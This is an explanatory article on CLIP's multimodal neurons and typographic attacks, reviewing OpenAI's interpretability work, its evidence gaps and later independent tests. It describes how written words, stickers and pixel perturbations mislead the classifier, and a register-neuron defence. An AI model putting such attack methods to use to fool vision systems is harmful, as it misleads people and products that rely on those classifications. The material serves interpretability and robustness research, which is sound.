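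Goh and colleagues considered typographic attacks both stronger and weaker than earlier physical attacks, which included a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier labeled a rifle from every angle. Typographic attacks are stronger because they require no programming or access to the model's weights, so anyone can carry them out, "including six year olds". The researchers considered them weaker because, in their view, they only work on models with multimodal neurons. They did not establish this, since their experiments did not include a model that reads but lacks such neurons.

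Goh and colleagues also compared CLIP's errors with the Stroop effect, the difficulty people have in naming the colour of a word's ink when the word spells a different colour. People slow down on such words, which CLIP can't do. When they had CLIP choose the colour to complete "my favorite word, written in the color", it very often chose the wrong one.

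## What the multimodal neurons respond to

Goh and colleagues looked for multimodal neurons in the last convolutional layer of CLIP RN50x4's image encoder. Everything CLIP computes about a picture passes through this layer on its way to the image vector. The layer has 2,560 neurons, each with a 9 × 9 grid of activations, according to *Beyond Anecdotal Evidence*, a master's thesis on the same layer (Bocini, 2025). That is too many to study closely one by one, so Goh and colleagues surveyed the layer with quick methods and used slower ones only on a few neurons that interested them.

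### Strongest images and synthetic images

The simplest way to find what a neuron responds to is to look at the images that activate it most, but this can mislead when those images have several things in common. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in an older image model that responded to curves. The images that activated it most included many clocks, because clocks have curves.

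Feature visualization generates a synthetic picture that activates one neuron very strongly, without relying on existing pictures. It starts from random noise and adjusts it over many steps, following the gradient towards a higher activation of that neuron. An adversarial attack also follows the gradient, but towards a wrong class.

The technique works poorly for a neuron that responds to several kinds of picture, such as faces and words. It tends to draw all of these "facets" at once, which makes no sense to a viewer, or to draw only one. Goh and colleagues therefore developed faceted feature visualization, which steers the picture towards a chosen theme. They collected pictures on the theme and trained a linear probe on a lower layer of the model to tell them from ordinary pictures. Then they looked for the picture x that maximises

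f(g(x)) + wᵀ( g(x) ⊙ ∇f(g(x)) )

Here g is the part of the network up to the lower layer, so g(x) is the list of that layer's activations. The function f is the part from that layer to the neuron, w is the list of the probe's weights, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry.

The first term is the neuron's activation. In the second term, the gradient ∇f(g(x)) shows how much the neuron's activation would rise for a small increase in each lower-layer activation. Multiplying the gradient by those lower-layer activations roughly measures how much each lower-layer feature contributes to the neuron. The probe's weights then reward contributions from features typical of the theme and penalise the others.

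A simpler second term, wᵀg(x), would reward the theme wherever it appeared. If the theme were faces, it would reward eyes and noses even if they had no effect on the neuron. In the version above, a feature that has no effect on the neuron has a gradient of zero, so it adds nothing to the term. Goh and colleagues found that their version produced far better pictures, and they believe this filtering is the reason.

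When such a picture contains a face, the useful evidence is whose face it is or what expression it has. The presence of a face alone doesn't show that the neuron responds to faces, because the researchers asked for one.

Later work gives more reason to treat a visualization as only a suggestion of what a neuron responds to, which real images have to confirm. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, modified a network so that the visualizations of its neurons showed arbitrary pictures, such as the Mona Lisa, while its accuracy on photographs barely changed. They also found that unmodified networks process synthetic pictures and photographs along largely different paths. Bocini made synthetic pictures for a CLIP neuron that responds to Donald Trump. These pictures activated the neuron more strongly than any of the photographs did, but they looked like abstract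 patterns, and nobody in the experiment recognised Trump in them. Other versions of the technique add constraints that make the pictures easier to recognise, but those pictures often activate the neuron less strongly.

### Written words and hand-labelled images

To find out which words activate a neuron, Goh and colleagues turned dictionary words into images and ran these through the image encoder. Hough, Liu and Ryan did the same with a smaller CLIP model for *CLIP enrichment circuits*, but found that the neuron that responded most to an image of the word "Trump" responded to text in general. They therefore also recorded the activations for the meaningless string "eeeeee" and subtracted these from the activations for the word, which left the part of the response that was specific to it.

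The words that activate each neuron most strongly also give a rough count of regional neurons. For 64 of RN50x4's 2,560 neurons (2.5%), the top five words were all explicitly geographic, such as the names of countries and cities. This count leaves out neurons like one for Canada that responds to "hockey". Using looser definitions, Goh and colleagues put the share of regional neurons at 4% to 8%.

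The slowest method was to label images by hand across a neuron's whole range of activations. The researchers divided this range into equal intervals and drew a fixed number of images for each. Very strong activations are so rare that filling the highest intervals meant searching through millions of images. A person then sorted the images into categories without seeing the activations. The resulting plot shows what share of the images at each level of activation belongs to each category. Cammarata labelled more than 1,500 images for these plots.

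One of the plots covers what Goh and colleagues call the East Africa neuron. Its strongest activations came mainly from flags, country names and other national symbols. Medium-strength activations, which are much more common, came mostly from images of people of African descent. Someone who looked only at the strongest activations would have missed this. The label is also questionable, since the word that activates the neuron most is "Ghana", a country in West Africa.

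Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested how well people can predict a neuron's response from example images. Participants saw nine images that activated a neuron strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new images would activate it more. They were right about 80% of the time when the new images were also the most extreme ones available, compared with 50% for guessing. For a CLIP ResNet-50, their accuracy fell sharply when the strongly activating image came from the 99th percentile instead of the very top. The neurons came from many layers, and participants did better on CLIP's later layers than on its early ones, so neurons in the last layer may be easier to understand than average.

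### A sample of 50 neurons

Goh and colleagues sampled 50 neurons from the layer and judged 76% to be interpretable. Another 18% were polysemantic, meaning they responded to several apparently unrelated things, each of which made sense by itself. The researchers could not interpret the remaining 6%.

The sample had only 50 neurons, so these percentages represent 38, 9 and 3 neurons. The 95% confidence interval for the interpretable share is 64% to 88%. This accounts for sampling error, but not for the possibility that another person would have sorted the same neurons differently. The researchers who judged whether a neuron made sense had also proposed the labels.

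The 76% figure also doesn't measure how many neurons are multimodal. A neuron that detects watermarks, for example, is interpretable but doesn't respond to the written form of any concept. The layer also contains neurons for art styles and for the number of people or things in a picture. Below are some of the neurons that Goh and colleagues reported respond to both pictures and words.

| Neuron | Pictures | Written words |
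|---|---|---|
| Yellow | yellow things | "yellow", "banana", "lemon" |
| Happiness | smiles | "joy" |
| Surprise | shocked faces, even when mostly hidden | "OMG!", "WTF" |
| LGBT | Pride flags, rainbows | "LGBT" |
| Mental illness | sad or stressed faces and drugs (weakly) | "depression", "therapy", "psycho" |

### Spider-Man

The Spider-Man neuron, number 244, responds to photographs of the superhero in costume, to comics and drawings of him, and to an image of the word "spider". OpenAI compared it to the Halle Berry cell. For contrast, Goh and colleagues show a neuron from Inception v1, an older network trained on ImageNet, which responds to photographs of faces but hardly at all to drawings of faces or to text.

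The neuron also responds to real spiders, to Peter Parker (Spider-Man's secret identity), and to heroes and villains from the films and comics. It is hard to say which single concept the neuron stands for, because a spider and a comic-book villain don't look alike or belong to the same category, and are connected only through Spider-Man.

Other neurons have similarly loose boundaries. One for Barack Obama also responds to Michelle Obama, one for morning responds to pictures of breakfast, and one for Hitler responds weakly to German food. Goh and colleagues therefore compared the neurons to the topics that language models learn from words that occur in similar contexts. They were wary of the term "concept neurons" because it might encourage people to read too much into the neurons.

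### Donald Trump

Goh and colleagues studied the Trump neuron in most detail, using about 650 labelled images. Over 90% of the images that activated it by more than 30 standard deviations were related to Trump. These included photographs, caricatures and effigies of him, and political symbols such as "Make America Great Again" hats. The neuron responded more weakly to people who had worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon.

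The 90% figure is the neuron's precision, the share of strongly activating images that show something related to Trump. It does not measure recall, the share of all Trump images that activate the neuron strongly. Suppose that a million images include 1,000 of Trump, and that the neuron responds strongly to 200 of these and to 20 others. Its precision is 200 out of 220, or 91%, but its recall is only 20%. The other 800 pictures of Trump are among almost a million images with weak activations, and a random sample of 100 of those would have only about an 8% chance of including even one.

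These numbers are invented, but the same problem arose in the curve study, which introduced this kind of plot. Most of the images labelled as curves appeared to activate the neuron weakly or not at all. Cammarata and colleagues attributed this at least partly to labelling errors, and decided against publishing a recall figure because such errors would dominate it.

High precision also can't show that "Trump" is the right label. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives the example of a neuron that responds only to pets. The label "animal" fits every image that activates it just as well as "pet" does, because every pet is an animal. Similarly, "American politics" might fit the images that most strongly activate the Trump neuron at least as well as "Trump" does. Deciding between the two labels requires testing the neuron on images of other politicians.

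In a second experiment, Goh and colleagues searched Google Images for eleven people, each "giving a speech at a microphone", and compared the neuron's median activation for each person. Since everyone was doing the same thing, the setting could not explain the differences. Trump activated the neuron most, ahead of politicians such as Hillary Clinton and Ted Cruz, so the neuron doesn't respond equally to everyone in American politics.

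This experiment also provides some evidence about recall, because it started from pictures of Trump instead of from strong activations. But the researchers had removed photographs in which the person's face was not clear. In Bocini's later test, which also used hand-checked web images, the average activations for Trump and for other subjects were 8.4 standard deviations apart, which implies that the two groups hardly overlap. The neuron therefore seems to detect clear pictures of Trump reliably, but it is less certain how well it detects him when he is small or half-hidden in an ordinary news photograph.

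Among the labelled images, rainbow flags and pictures of Martin Luther King Jr. unexpectedly drove the neuron's value well below zero. Only four labelled images concerned Black or gay rights, so the researchers collected ten more for each subject. Most of the new images gave values between about −3 and −6 standard deviations. However, the layer replaces negative values with zero before passing them on, so through this neuron a rainbow flag has the same effect on the rest of CLIP as an image that gives a slightly negative value.

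### People and places without a neuron

Trump was the only person for whom Goh and colleagues found a neuron in every CLIP model they examined. Whether a person has a neuron seems to depend partly on chance, and partly on how often the person appears in the training data and how strongly people react to them. OpenAI collected the data in 2019, and the researchers thought data from 2016 would probably have produced a Hillary Clinton neuron too.

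CLIP recognises far more people than it has person neurons. It represents most of them by combinations of neurons, often ones for related subjects. For example, the Trump neuron's weak response to Pence is part of how CLIP represents Pence. CLIP could also often identify San Francisco, and sometimes even the neighbourhood, in photographs taken by OpenAI's researchers. The researchers found no San Francisco neuron, and no simple combination of ideas such as "California" and "city" that represented San Francisco. They suspected that the information lies in a particular mixture of many neurons' activations, called a direction, or in something more complicated.

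### Meaning and spelling

The image encoder turns a written word into a list of activations, which can be used to compare words. Goh and colleagues turned each word into an image, recorded the activations, and subtracted the average over 10,000 English words. They called the result an image-based word embedding. The subtraction removes what all the images share, which is black letters on a white background. Without it, "Terrorism" and "Muslim" have a cosine similarity of about 0.98, mostly because of the shared background. After the subtraction, "Terrorist" and "Muslims" still have a similarity of 0.52, higher than "Terrorist" has with any other word that doesn't contain "terror", which shows that CLIP has learned a prejudice along with the meanings of words.

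In CLIP, the nearest neighbours of "France" include "French", "Paris" and "Notre". In an embedding that a language model learned from ordinary text, they were other countries, such as Austria and Belgium. CLIP's list groups words by subject, which fits the comparison of its neurons with topics. But it also includes "Francis" and "Pairs", which merely look like "France" and "Paris". Similarly, the neighbours of "xbox" include "Nintendo", which is related in subject, and "Lightbox", which is only spelled similarly.

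Some neurons seem to track spelling more than meaning. One responds to "-ing", and its response is roughly stronger the fewer letters one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the text in the picture into that string. It responds to rotated text and to different font sizes, so it isn't just matching a fixed pattern of pixels. Goh and colleagues suspected that such neurons help CLIP represent words it can't fully read, much as a child spells out an unfamiliar word. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) also reports neurons tuned to the shapes of text in CLIP's vision transformers.

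With word embeddings, taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives a vector near "queen". Goh and colleagues could reproduce this in some cases with images of the words, but only after excluding the spelling neurons.

CLIP also responds to the meaning of some non-English words, although OpenAI had filtered the training data to be English. A "positivity" neuron responds to "Thank You", "Merci", "Danke", "Gracias" and the Indonesian "Selamat". The researchers found no neuron that responded to the meaning of words in non-Latin scripts, such as Arabic, Chinese and Japanese. These scripts did activate the neurons for the matching regions, so CLIP can identify a sign as Japanese but apparently can't interpret the words.

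### Neurons that mix unrelated things

Polysemantic neurons, which respond to unrelated things, are common in image models. Inception v1, for example, has one that responds to cars and to the heads of cats. Goh and colleagues were struck that in CLIP the unrelated things often had similar names. One neuron responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and people called Philip. Another responds to actors and velociraptors.

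They called such neurons "conjoined", meaning that two concepts overlap superficially in one facet, here the look of the written word, and the neuron then responds to everything else connected with either of them. They suggested that the mixture might be left over from early in training, when the model couldn't yet tell the words apart, or that it might let CLIP fit more concepts into a limited number of neurons. They didn't rule out coincidence, since each concept has many facets and some will overlap by chance. Confusion through shared words also appears in later work. *From What to How* lists 76 errors of a CLIP vision transformer involving words with two meanings and 78 involving compound nouns.

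Hough, Liu and Ryan traced how one mixed neuron in the smaller model gets its activation. The last layer adds the unchanged output of an earlier layer to the result of new convolutions. In this neuron, the earlier layer's output responded to the word "you" and the new convolutions responded to bloody wounds. But the earlier layer's output supplied 99.66% of the total, and all the images that activated the neuron most strongly showed the word.

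The students wondered whether a Trump neuron might arise in the same way, from a detector for his name and a detector for his face. But about 86% of the neurons in the layer got more than 90% of their input from the earlier output. The students measured this with synthetic pictures, which may not reflect how the model processes photographs. If the figure is roughly right, CLIP usually combines the word and the picture before the last group of convolutions.

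## How the neurons were said to cause the errors

OpenAI illustrated its explanation of typographic attacks with the finance neuron, number 1330 in the last convolutional layer, which responds both to piggy banks and to dollar signs. Written out as an argument, the explanation has three premises:

1. Some neurons respond both to an object and to its written name or symbols.
2. The classifier computes the class from these neurons.
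3. Text in the picture can drive them strongly enough to outweigh the object.

If all three premises are true, writing on a picture changes how CLIP classifies it. Goh and colleagues gave some evidence for each, but did not report an experiment in which blocking such a neuron made the attack fail.

### Do words and objects share neurons?

The surveys of the layer leave little doubt that some neurons respond to both a thing and its written name. But the explanation also requires that text change the answer through these neurons rather than through others. CLIP has neurons that respond only to text, and these might cause the same errors. Training could have linked a neuron for the written word "pizza" directly to sentences about pizza, without involving any neuron that also responds to the food.

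Arias, Baldrich and Vanrell (2025), in *Color in Visual-Language Models*, showed a CLIP ResNet colour names written in other colours and sorted its neurons by what activated them. Text-selective neurons responded to one colour name whatever the colour of its letters, while multimodal colour neurons responded to the name and to the colour itself. The text-selective neurons were common, especially in the deepest layers. The multimodal neurons were fewer and also appeared in early layers. When the words were on a white background, CLIP chose the written colour for 81% of the pictures and the colour of the letters for 17%. This preference for text may have come from neurons that respond only to the word.

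Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022), in *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, tested sharing more directly by leaving out the text encoder. They used only the image encoder of a CLIP vision transformer to compare photographs with pictures of written class names. For 10.6% of ImageNet photographs, the most similar of the 1,000 written names was the right one. That is about a hundred times better than guessing, so written words and the things they name have something in common inside the encoder. But the model was right for 56.7% of the photographs when it compared them with typed class names, using the text encoder as usual.

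The same model could also match pictures of random letter strings to the typed strings, picking the right one out of 20,000 in 62% of cases. Random strings have no meaning for a concept neuron to respond to, so CLIP must have some way of matching text by its spelling.

Lemesle, Sawayama and colleagues (*Language-biased image classification*, 2022) concluded that CLIP's image encoder shares no representations between words and pictures. They wrote "animal" across 156 pictures from five categories and measured how similar the image vectors were. If the word had the same effect as a picture of an animal, it should have changed the vectors of animal pictures differently from the rest. Instead, all the pictures became more alike, regardless of category. Several CLIP models gave this result, including RN50x4, the model in which OpenAI had found the multimodal neurons. This is decent evidence against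 sharing as a general rule, but weaker evidence against a few shared neurons, because a small change in similarity can flip CLIP's answer and might not show up in a comparison of whole vectors.

The best evidence that written dollar signs and real piggy banks share activations is still that the attacks work on the linear probe. Most of the ImageNet photographs used to fit the probe presumably contain no relevant writing, so fitting would probably have given little weight to a neuron that responds only to written dollar signs. But these shared activations could come from one finance neuron or from many neurons.

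### Computing the class from a few neurons

To see which neurons matter for which class, Goh and colleagues fitted a sparse linear probe that used three neurons per class on average. It had about 3,000 weights for 1,000 classes, while a full probe on the layer's 2,560 neurons would have 2.56 million. The right class was among the probe's five highest-scoring classes for 56.4% of pictures, compared with 0.5% for guessing. Many of the weights made sense. For example, bird neurons raised the scores for bald eagle, magpie and albatross, and a pair of string neurons raised the scores for violin, cello and banjo.

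So a classifier can be fairly accurate using only a few neurons that people can name. But the probe that the researchers attacked was much more accurate, ranking the right class first for 74.2% of pictures. It must have used information that the sparse classifier lacked, and an attack could exploit that information too.

Zero-shot classification has no fitted weights to inspect, because the weights come from the sentence. Goh and colleagues approximated the score with this formula:

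score(I, T) = xᵀ W t / (|x| |t|)

Here x is the list of the 2,560 neurons' activations for image I, and t is the vector that the text encoder computes for sentence T. W is a table of numbers fixed after training, with one row per neuron and one column per entry of t. The ᵀ means that x is written as a row, so the multiplication yields a single number, and |x| and |t| are the lengths of the two vectors. The top of the fraction is bilinear, meaning that doubling either x or t doubles it.

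Multiplying W by t gives one weight wₙ for each neuron, and the numerator becomes Σₙ wₙxₙ, the same kind of weighted sum as in a linear probe. The phrase "a photo of a piggy bank" therefore produces a list of neuron weights. If OpenAI's explanation is right, the finance neuron should have one of the largest weights.

Goh and colleagues checked the formula on words for emotions. According to its weights, "bored" was a combination of a "relaxed" neuron and a "grumpy" neuron. For each combination in the article, they took the neuron with the largest weight, raised its activation while the model processed a blank image, and confirmed that the emotion word's score went up. This causal test shows that these neurons can raise a score when the image is blank, but not that the score depends on them when the image has content.

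The researchers also edited these combinations by hand to remove neurons that respond to bigrams, which are pairs of neighbouring letters or words. Sentences about feelings had apparently also given weight to neurons that respond to pieces of text, as one would expect if a written word could raise the zero-shot score through its spelling.

Goh and colleagues called their approximation "somewhat extreme", mainly because it ignores position. The layer's output is a 9 × 9 grid, and an attention step sets how much each of the 81 positions counts. If the activations were the same at every position, this step would make no difference to the weighted sum. In a typographic attack they differ greatly, because some positions contain letters and others contain a dog. The text could then change the answer because the attention step gives more weight to the positions with letters, even if the neurons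 there are no more active than those responding to the dog.

Bu and Gandelsman (2025), in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, worked out the last step exactly. The image vector is the sum

Σₙ Σₕ Σᵢ aₕᵢ zᵢₙ vₙₕ

where zᵢₙ is the activation of neuron n at position i, aₕᵢ is the attention that head h pays to that position, and vₙₕ is a fixed vector for the neuron and head together. One neuron can therefore push the image vector in a different direction through each head. In RN50x16, a larger relative of RN50x4, a neuron for butterflies contributed most strongly through one head when the picture showed butterfly patterns on clothing.

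When Bu and Gandelsman restricted each neuron to one direction, zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet fell from 70.7% to 66.9%. A single direction is therefore a fair approximation of a neuron's influence, at least on ordinary pictures.

Bu and Gandelsman found less support for the idea that a few neurons decide the class. When they kept only the 10% of neurons with the largest contributions and set the other neurons' contributions to their averages, accuracy was nearly 38 points lower than when they did the same with neuron-head pairs. The whole model's accuracy was 70.7%, so accuracy with only the top neurons was probably no higher than about 33%. But they kept the same neurons for every image, so each class might still depend on a few neurons of its own.

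### From dollar signs to a piggy bank

The following example shows how dollar signs could change the class score. The finance neuron is real, but the other neurons and all the numbers are invented.

| Neuron | Activation without text | Activation with "$$$" | Weight for "piggy bank" | Weight for "poodle" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance (1330) | 0 | 20 | 0.4 | 0 |
| China ornaments | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0 |
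| Dogs | 12 | 10 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Curly fur | 6 | 5 | 0 | 0.3 |

Without the text, "piggy bank" scores 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 and "poodle" scores 0.4 × 12 + 0.3 × 6 = 6.6. Softmax turns these scores into odds of e^6.3, or about 545 to 1, in favour of "poodle". The dollar signs cover part of the dog, which lowers the score for "poodle" to 5.5. They also activate the finance neuron, which raises the score for "piggy bank" to 0.4 × 20 + 0.3 = 8.3. The odds are now e^2.8, or about 16 to 1, in favour of "piggy bank".

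In this example, the attack works only if the finance neuron's activation is above 13. At 10, the neuron would be responding clearly to the dollar signs, but the probe would still label the picture "poodle". This might be why the dollar signs made the real probe misclassify only about a third of the pictures, while "trash" made it misclassify almost all of them.

The researchers could have checked this by comparing the finance neuron's activation on pictures where the attack succeeded and pictures where it failed, but the published text gives no activations for the attacked pictures. The main evidence that text drives the neurons strongly enough is therefore the success of the attacks, which the premise was supposed to explain.

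### Switching the neuron off

A better test would be to set the finance neuron to zero, rerun the dollar-sign attack on the same pictures, and count how often the probe still labels them "piggy bank". In the example above, setting the neuron to zero lowers the "piggy bank" score from 8.3 to 0.3, so "poodle" has the highest score again.

But suppose the dollar signs activate the finance neuron more weakly, so it contributes only 2 points, and many other neurons contribute another 6. The score for "piggy bank" would again be 8.3, and the model's output would look the same. With the finance neuron off, "piggy bank" would still score 6.3, ahead of "poodle" at 5.5. Either an ablation or a list of each neuron's contribution to the score would distinguish the two cases, but the published text of the 2021 work reports neither for any of the attacks.

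The ablation should also make the probe worse at recognising real piggy banks. If it stopped the attack without affecting recognition of real piggy banks, the attack would depend on a neuron that the probe uses only for text. Switching off randomly chosen neurons would provide a baseline.

*Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) describes a similar, earlier experiment by Bau on a network that classifies scenes. Removing a single unit that responded to snow lowered the network's accuracy on "ski resort" by 9–10%.

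The closest thing to the missing test came a year after OpenAI's article, but it used a different kind of model. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) trained a small ResNet on ten classes, with the correct class name written in the corner of half the training pictures, and then tested it on pictures with a random class name in the corner. The ResNet's accuracy was 58.8%, compared with 69.9% on pictures without misleading labels.

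An automatic tool described 300 of the 1,024 neurons examined as related to text. Deleting 13 of these raised accuracy by 4.9 points, while a similar procedure that ignored the descriptions raised it by less than 1 point. A small number of text neurons therefore caused some of the errors, although deleting them recovered less than half of the lost accuracy.

Even if ablating a few neurons stopped the attacks, that would not necessarily support OpenAI's explanation. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) reports a defence against typographic attacks that modifies only about 0.02% of CLIP's neurons. These "register neurons" produce unusually large activations at a few image patches. The defence moves these activations onto the patches with text, which in effect masks the text. This stops CLIP from using the text at all, so the defence's success doesn't show which neurons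 normally connect the text to a class.

The name "finance neuron" may also be a poor guide to what the neuron does in ordinary classification. Researchers usually name a neuron after the images that activate it most. Oikarinen and Weng, in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, found that the highest activations account for only a very small part of a neuron's causal effect, and that the inputs that activate it more weakly are often very different. This matters less for an attack that drives the neuron to a high value than for explaining why the probe gave the neuron its weight.

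Bocini later scored ten neurons in the same layer, with causal impact counting for a quarter of the overall score. Work on typographic attacks has since turned largely to vision transformers. For instance, *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* looks for the attention heads responsible in these models.

### Attacks and places without a neuron

The iPod and pizza attacks give the neuron explanation little support, because they came from the search through class names and the published text doesn't identify a neuron through which either attack works. In zero-shot classification, CLIP might match the spelling of the written word to the typed class name, although this can't explain attacks such as "trash" for a waste container.

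The missing San Francisco neuron is another problem for this explanation, because if CLIP can recognise the city without a dedicated neuron, a typographic attack may also work without one.

One could test whether a typographic attack needs a neuron for its target by writing "San Francisco", which has no neuron of its own, across photographs of other cities. If CLIP then answered "San Francisco", the attack would not need one. A larger test could use people's names, because CLIP recognises many people who have no neuron of their own. If written names reliably misled CLIP only when the person named had a neuron, that would be strong evidence for OpenAI's explanation.

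A defender could reply that a combination of neurons can have the same effect as a single one, and OpenAI described CLIP's concepts as combining in an "almost linear" way. But this makes the explanation much less informative, because everything a CLIP ResNet computes about a picture passes through this layer. Any text that changes the answer must therefore change some combination of its activations.

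### "Fallacies of abstraction"

OpenAI called errors like the piggy bank "fallacies of abstraction". CLIP can recognise a thing in a photograph, a cartoon or a statue because its neurons respond to the general idea. According to OpenAI, the same neurons also generalise "across the literal and the iconic", so a symbol of money can have the same effect as an object that holds money.

OpenAI saw a similar oversimplification in how CLIP represents "intimate", which was as a soft smile plus hearts minus sickness. Goh and colleagues called this a "reductive understanding" because it excludes intimate moments with sick loved ones.

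The evidence suggests that the image encoder preserves the difference between a word and the object it names, although the phrase, taken literally, implies otherwise. Materzyńska and colleagues found projections of CLIP's vectors that largely separate spelling from visual content. If the encoder lost the difference, no classifier could use its output to tell an apple labelled "iPod" from a real iPod.

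The wording of the class descriptions also affects how often CLIP is fooled. Lemesle and colleagues wrote class names on pictures, and 74% of CLIP's answers changed when the candidates were sentences like "a photo of a dog". When every candidate sentence also mentioned the word written on the picture, only 35% changed. The errors therefore seem to come partly from how the classifier uses the image vector, not only from what the neurons have merged.

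Goh and colleagues claim that typographic attacks "only work for models with multimodal neurons." Trying the attacks on a model that reads but has no such neurons would test this. The claim would be false if the attacks worked and would gain support if they failed.

The small ResNet trained on pictures containing class names is a possible counterexample. Written names misled it even though it was trained with ten class labels and no captions. The researchers described one of its text neurons as responding to "words and letters", which doesn't sound multimodal. But they did not check whether other neurons responded to both an object and its written name, such as trucks and the word "truck", and a network trained on labelled pictures of trucks could well develop some.

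Such neurons would be hard to rule out in any model. Goh and colleagues thought that earlier image models might contain undiscovered multimodal neurons. If a defender can answer every counterexample by supposing that the neurons haven't been found yet, no experiment can refute the claim. To make it testable, someone would have to specify in advance how to search a model for multimodal neurons and when to conclude that it has none.

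## Independent tests from 2021 to 2024

Researchers outside OpenAI began testing typographic attacks within days of the article. Over the next three years, most of them varied the text, the picture and the candidate answers, or worked on the final image vector, rather than studying individual neurons. These experiments can't identify which neurons cause an error, but they can show how strongly text affects CLIP's answer and whether CLIP still detects the object under the text.

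### Stickers against pixels

In *Pixels still beat text*, Fort used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as frog, truck and deer. Fort handwrote the class names on paper and pasted images of them onto the photographs. Labeling all 10,000 test photographs with their correct class names raised CLIP's accuracy from 87.37% to 100%. This corrected all 1,263 mistakes, including a frog that CLIP had classified as a bird.

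The perfect score is less surprising than it looks, because the test used only ten words, and in most pictures the word matched an answer CLIP already gave. Fort found that wrong names, which are a harder test, typically flipped the answer, but did not count how often.

Fort then tried the older kind of attack, which makes tiny computed changes to the pixels, on pictures that already had a sticker. A sticker with the correct name makes a picture much easier to classify, but barely visible pixel changes still moved CLIP's answer to whatever class Fort chose. They also worked on pictures with a wrong sticker, moving the answer to a third class that was neither the object nor the word. When Fort alternated new stickers with new pixel changes on one picture, the answer matched whichever came last.

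The comparison somewhat favored the pixel changes, because Fort computed each set for one particular picture with its sticker already in place, whereas the stickers were the same for every picture. So the result shows that text doesn't always override other input in CLIP, but not that text has little influence.

Fort also tested whether the location of the pixel changes mattered. In one example, a sticker had made CLIP label a bird a "deer". Changing pixels across the whole picture made CLIP label it an "automobile" with 98% probability, and changing only the pixels outside the sticker gave 96%. Changing only the sticker often failed. Fort suggested that this might be because the sticker covers only a small area. In one such failure, the probability of "bird" rose again, which Fort took as a sign that the changes had made the word on the sticker harder for CLIP to read.

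In another test, Fort pasted the altered "deer" sticker onto new pictures. The probabilities of "deer" and "automobile" both rose a little, but the object in the picture still had the highest probability. The sticker's writing had therefore lost most of its effect, even though it had seemed fairly robust in its original place. Fort showed only two such examples and did not report whether an unaltered sticker would have changed the classification of those two pictures.

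Fort concluded that a sticker "should not be viewed as a traditional adversarial attack". Traditional attacks exploit changes that mean nothing to a person. A sticker with the word "deer" on it has a meaning that people understand and CLIP reads correctly, so whether "deer" is a wrong answer depends on what the question was.

### Spelling, size and position

In March 2021, Noever and Noever tested CLIP and ResNeXt, an image classifier that can't read, on more than a dozen kinds of misleading picture. They give individual examples but no success rates, so their results are best treated as leads for further testing.

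Some of these tests concern spelling. CLIP classified an apple with the word "bee" on it as a bee with more than 98% confidence. The word "beetle" also produced "bee". ImageNet has no class called just "beetle", but it has several kinds of beetle, such as "ground beetle" and "leaf beetle", so a model that went by the word's meaning should have preferred one of those. CLIP may have matched the letters instead, since "beetle" begins with "bee".

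Misspelled labels didn't always fool CLIP. When Noever and Noever changed "Granny", from the class name "Granny Smith", to "Grannie", CLIP went back to classifying the picture by what it showed. Misspelled labels still worked on a drawing of a golf ball. The golf ball may have been easier to mislabel because the drawing was stylised, but two pictures are too few to tell.

Larger labels also seemed to have more effect, though their wording may explain the difference. A small "bike" label on a photograph of a Model T Ford lowered CLIP's confidence without changing its answer, while larger labels reading "mountain bike" and "oxcart" did change it. Unlike "bike", both are ImageNet classes, so CLIP could give them as answers.

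The crossword example better isolates the effect of text size. On an empty crossword grid, the words "meat loaf" were enough to make CLIP predict "meat loaf". When other text filled the background, the words had to be much larger to have this effect. Other text apparently weakens the attack, as one would expect if each word contributes to the image vector.

Noever and Noever tested the effect of the text's position on a picture of a keyboard's space bar, which CLIP had classified as a typewriter keyboard. Writing "SPACE BAR" across the picture raised CLIP's confidence in the right class, "space bar". When they wrote the same letters on the keys, in the style of the keys, CLIP still classified it as a keyboard. Colour also made a difference in one picture, where black letters changed the classification and red ones did not. When they built the letters of the word "alphabet" out of spider webs,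 CLIP classified the picture as "spider web" despite the word.

Noever and Noever also repeated OpenAI's dollar-sign attack on new images. CLIP labeled a sign asking for help with hunger "piggy bank" when it had dollar signs over it, and gave the same label to a beggar's cup with a dollar sign and a banknote. This shows that the attack works on images other than poodles, but they did not measure the finance neuron, so their results don't show whether it is responsible.

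Noever and Noever's paper is also the likely origin of a phrase that later writers credit to OpenAI. *Not What You Asked For* (Iranmanesh and Liu, 2026), a study of typographic attacks on household robots, quotes the phrase "reading first, looking later" and attributes it to Goh and colleagues. Noever and Noever use almost the same words, with "reading first, look later" in their conclusion and "read first, look later" in their abstract. The phrase does not appear in *multimodal neurons*, the OpenAI blog post that accompanied the article by Goh and colleagues, or in the passage of the article that introduces typographic attacks. Noever and Noever did credit the observation itself to earlier authors, which probably explains the mix-up.

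The phrase is misleading as a description of CLIP because the image encoder processes the whole picture in one pass, with no earlier stage for reading text.

### Naming the note

Later in March 2021, Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, cautioned in the Alignment Newsletter against saying of the apple picture that "CLIP thinks it is looking at an iPod". Shah pointed out that CLIP had to complete a caption with a single ImageNet class, so it might well "know" that the picture showed a Granny Smith and a piece of paper with "iPod" written on it, but have no way to express this.

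The writer Gwern Branwen replied that the matter was "already solved", and linked to a Twitter thread by Noa Nabeshima and a video in which better-worded class descriptions greatly reduced the errors. Branwen wrote that these were attacks "only in the most generous interpretation possible", and that CLIP's ability to read at all was a point in its favor. Branwen compared the problem to ambiguous class names such as "crane", which can mean a bird or a machine. In the next issue of the Alignment Newsletter, Shah accepted this and now wrote that CLIP does "know" that it is looking at an apple with paper on it.

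The argument holds for the image vector. Changing the descriptions doesn't change the vector, so if a new description such as "an apple with a note saying iPod" scores highest, the vector must still contain some information about the apple.

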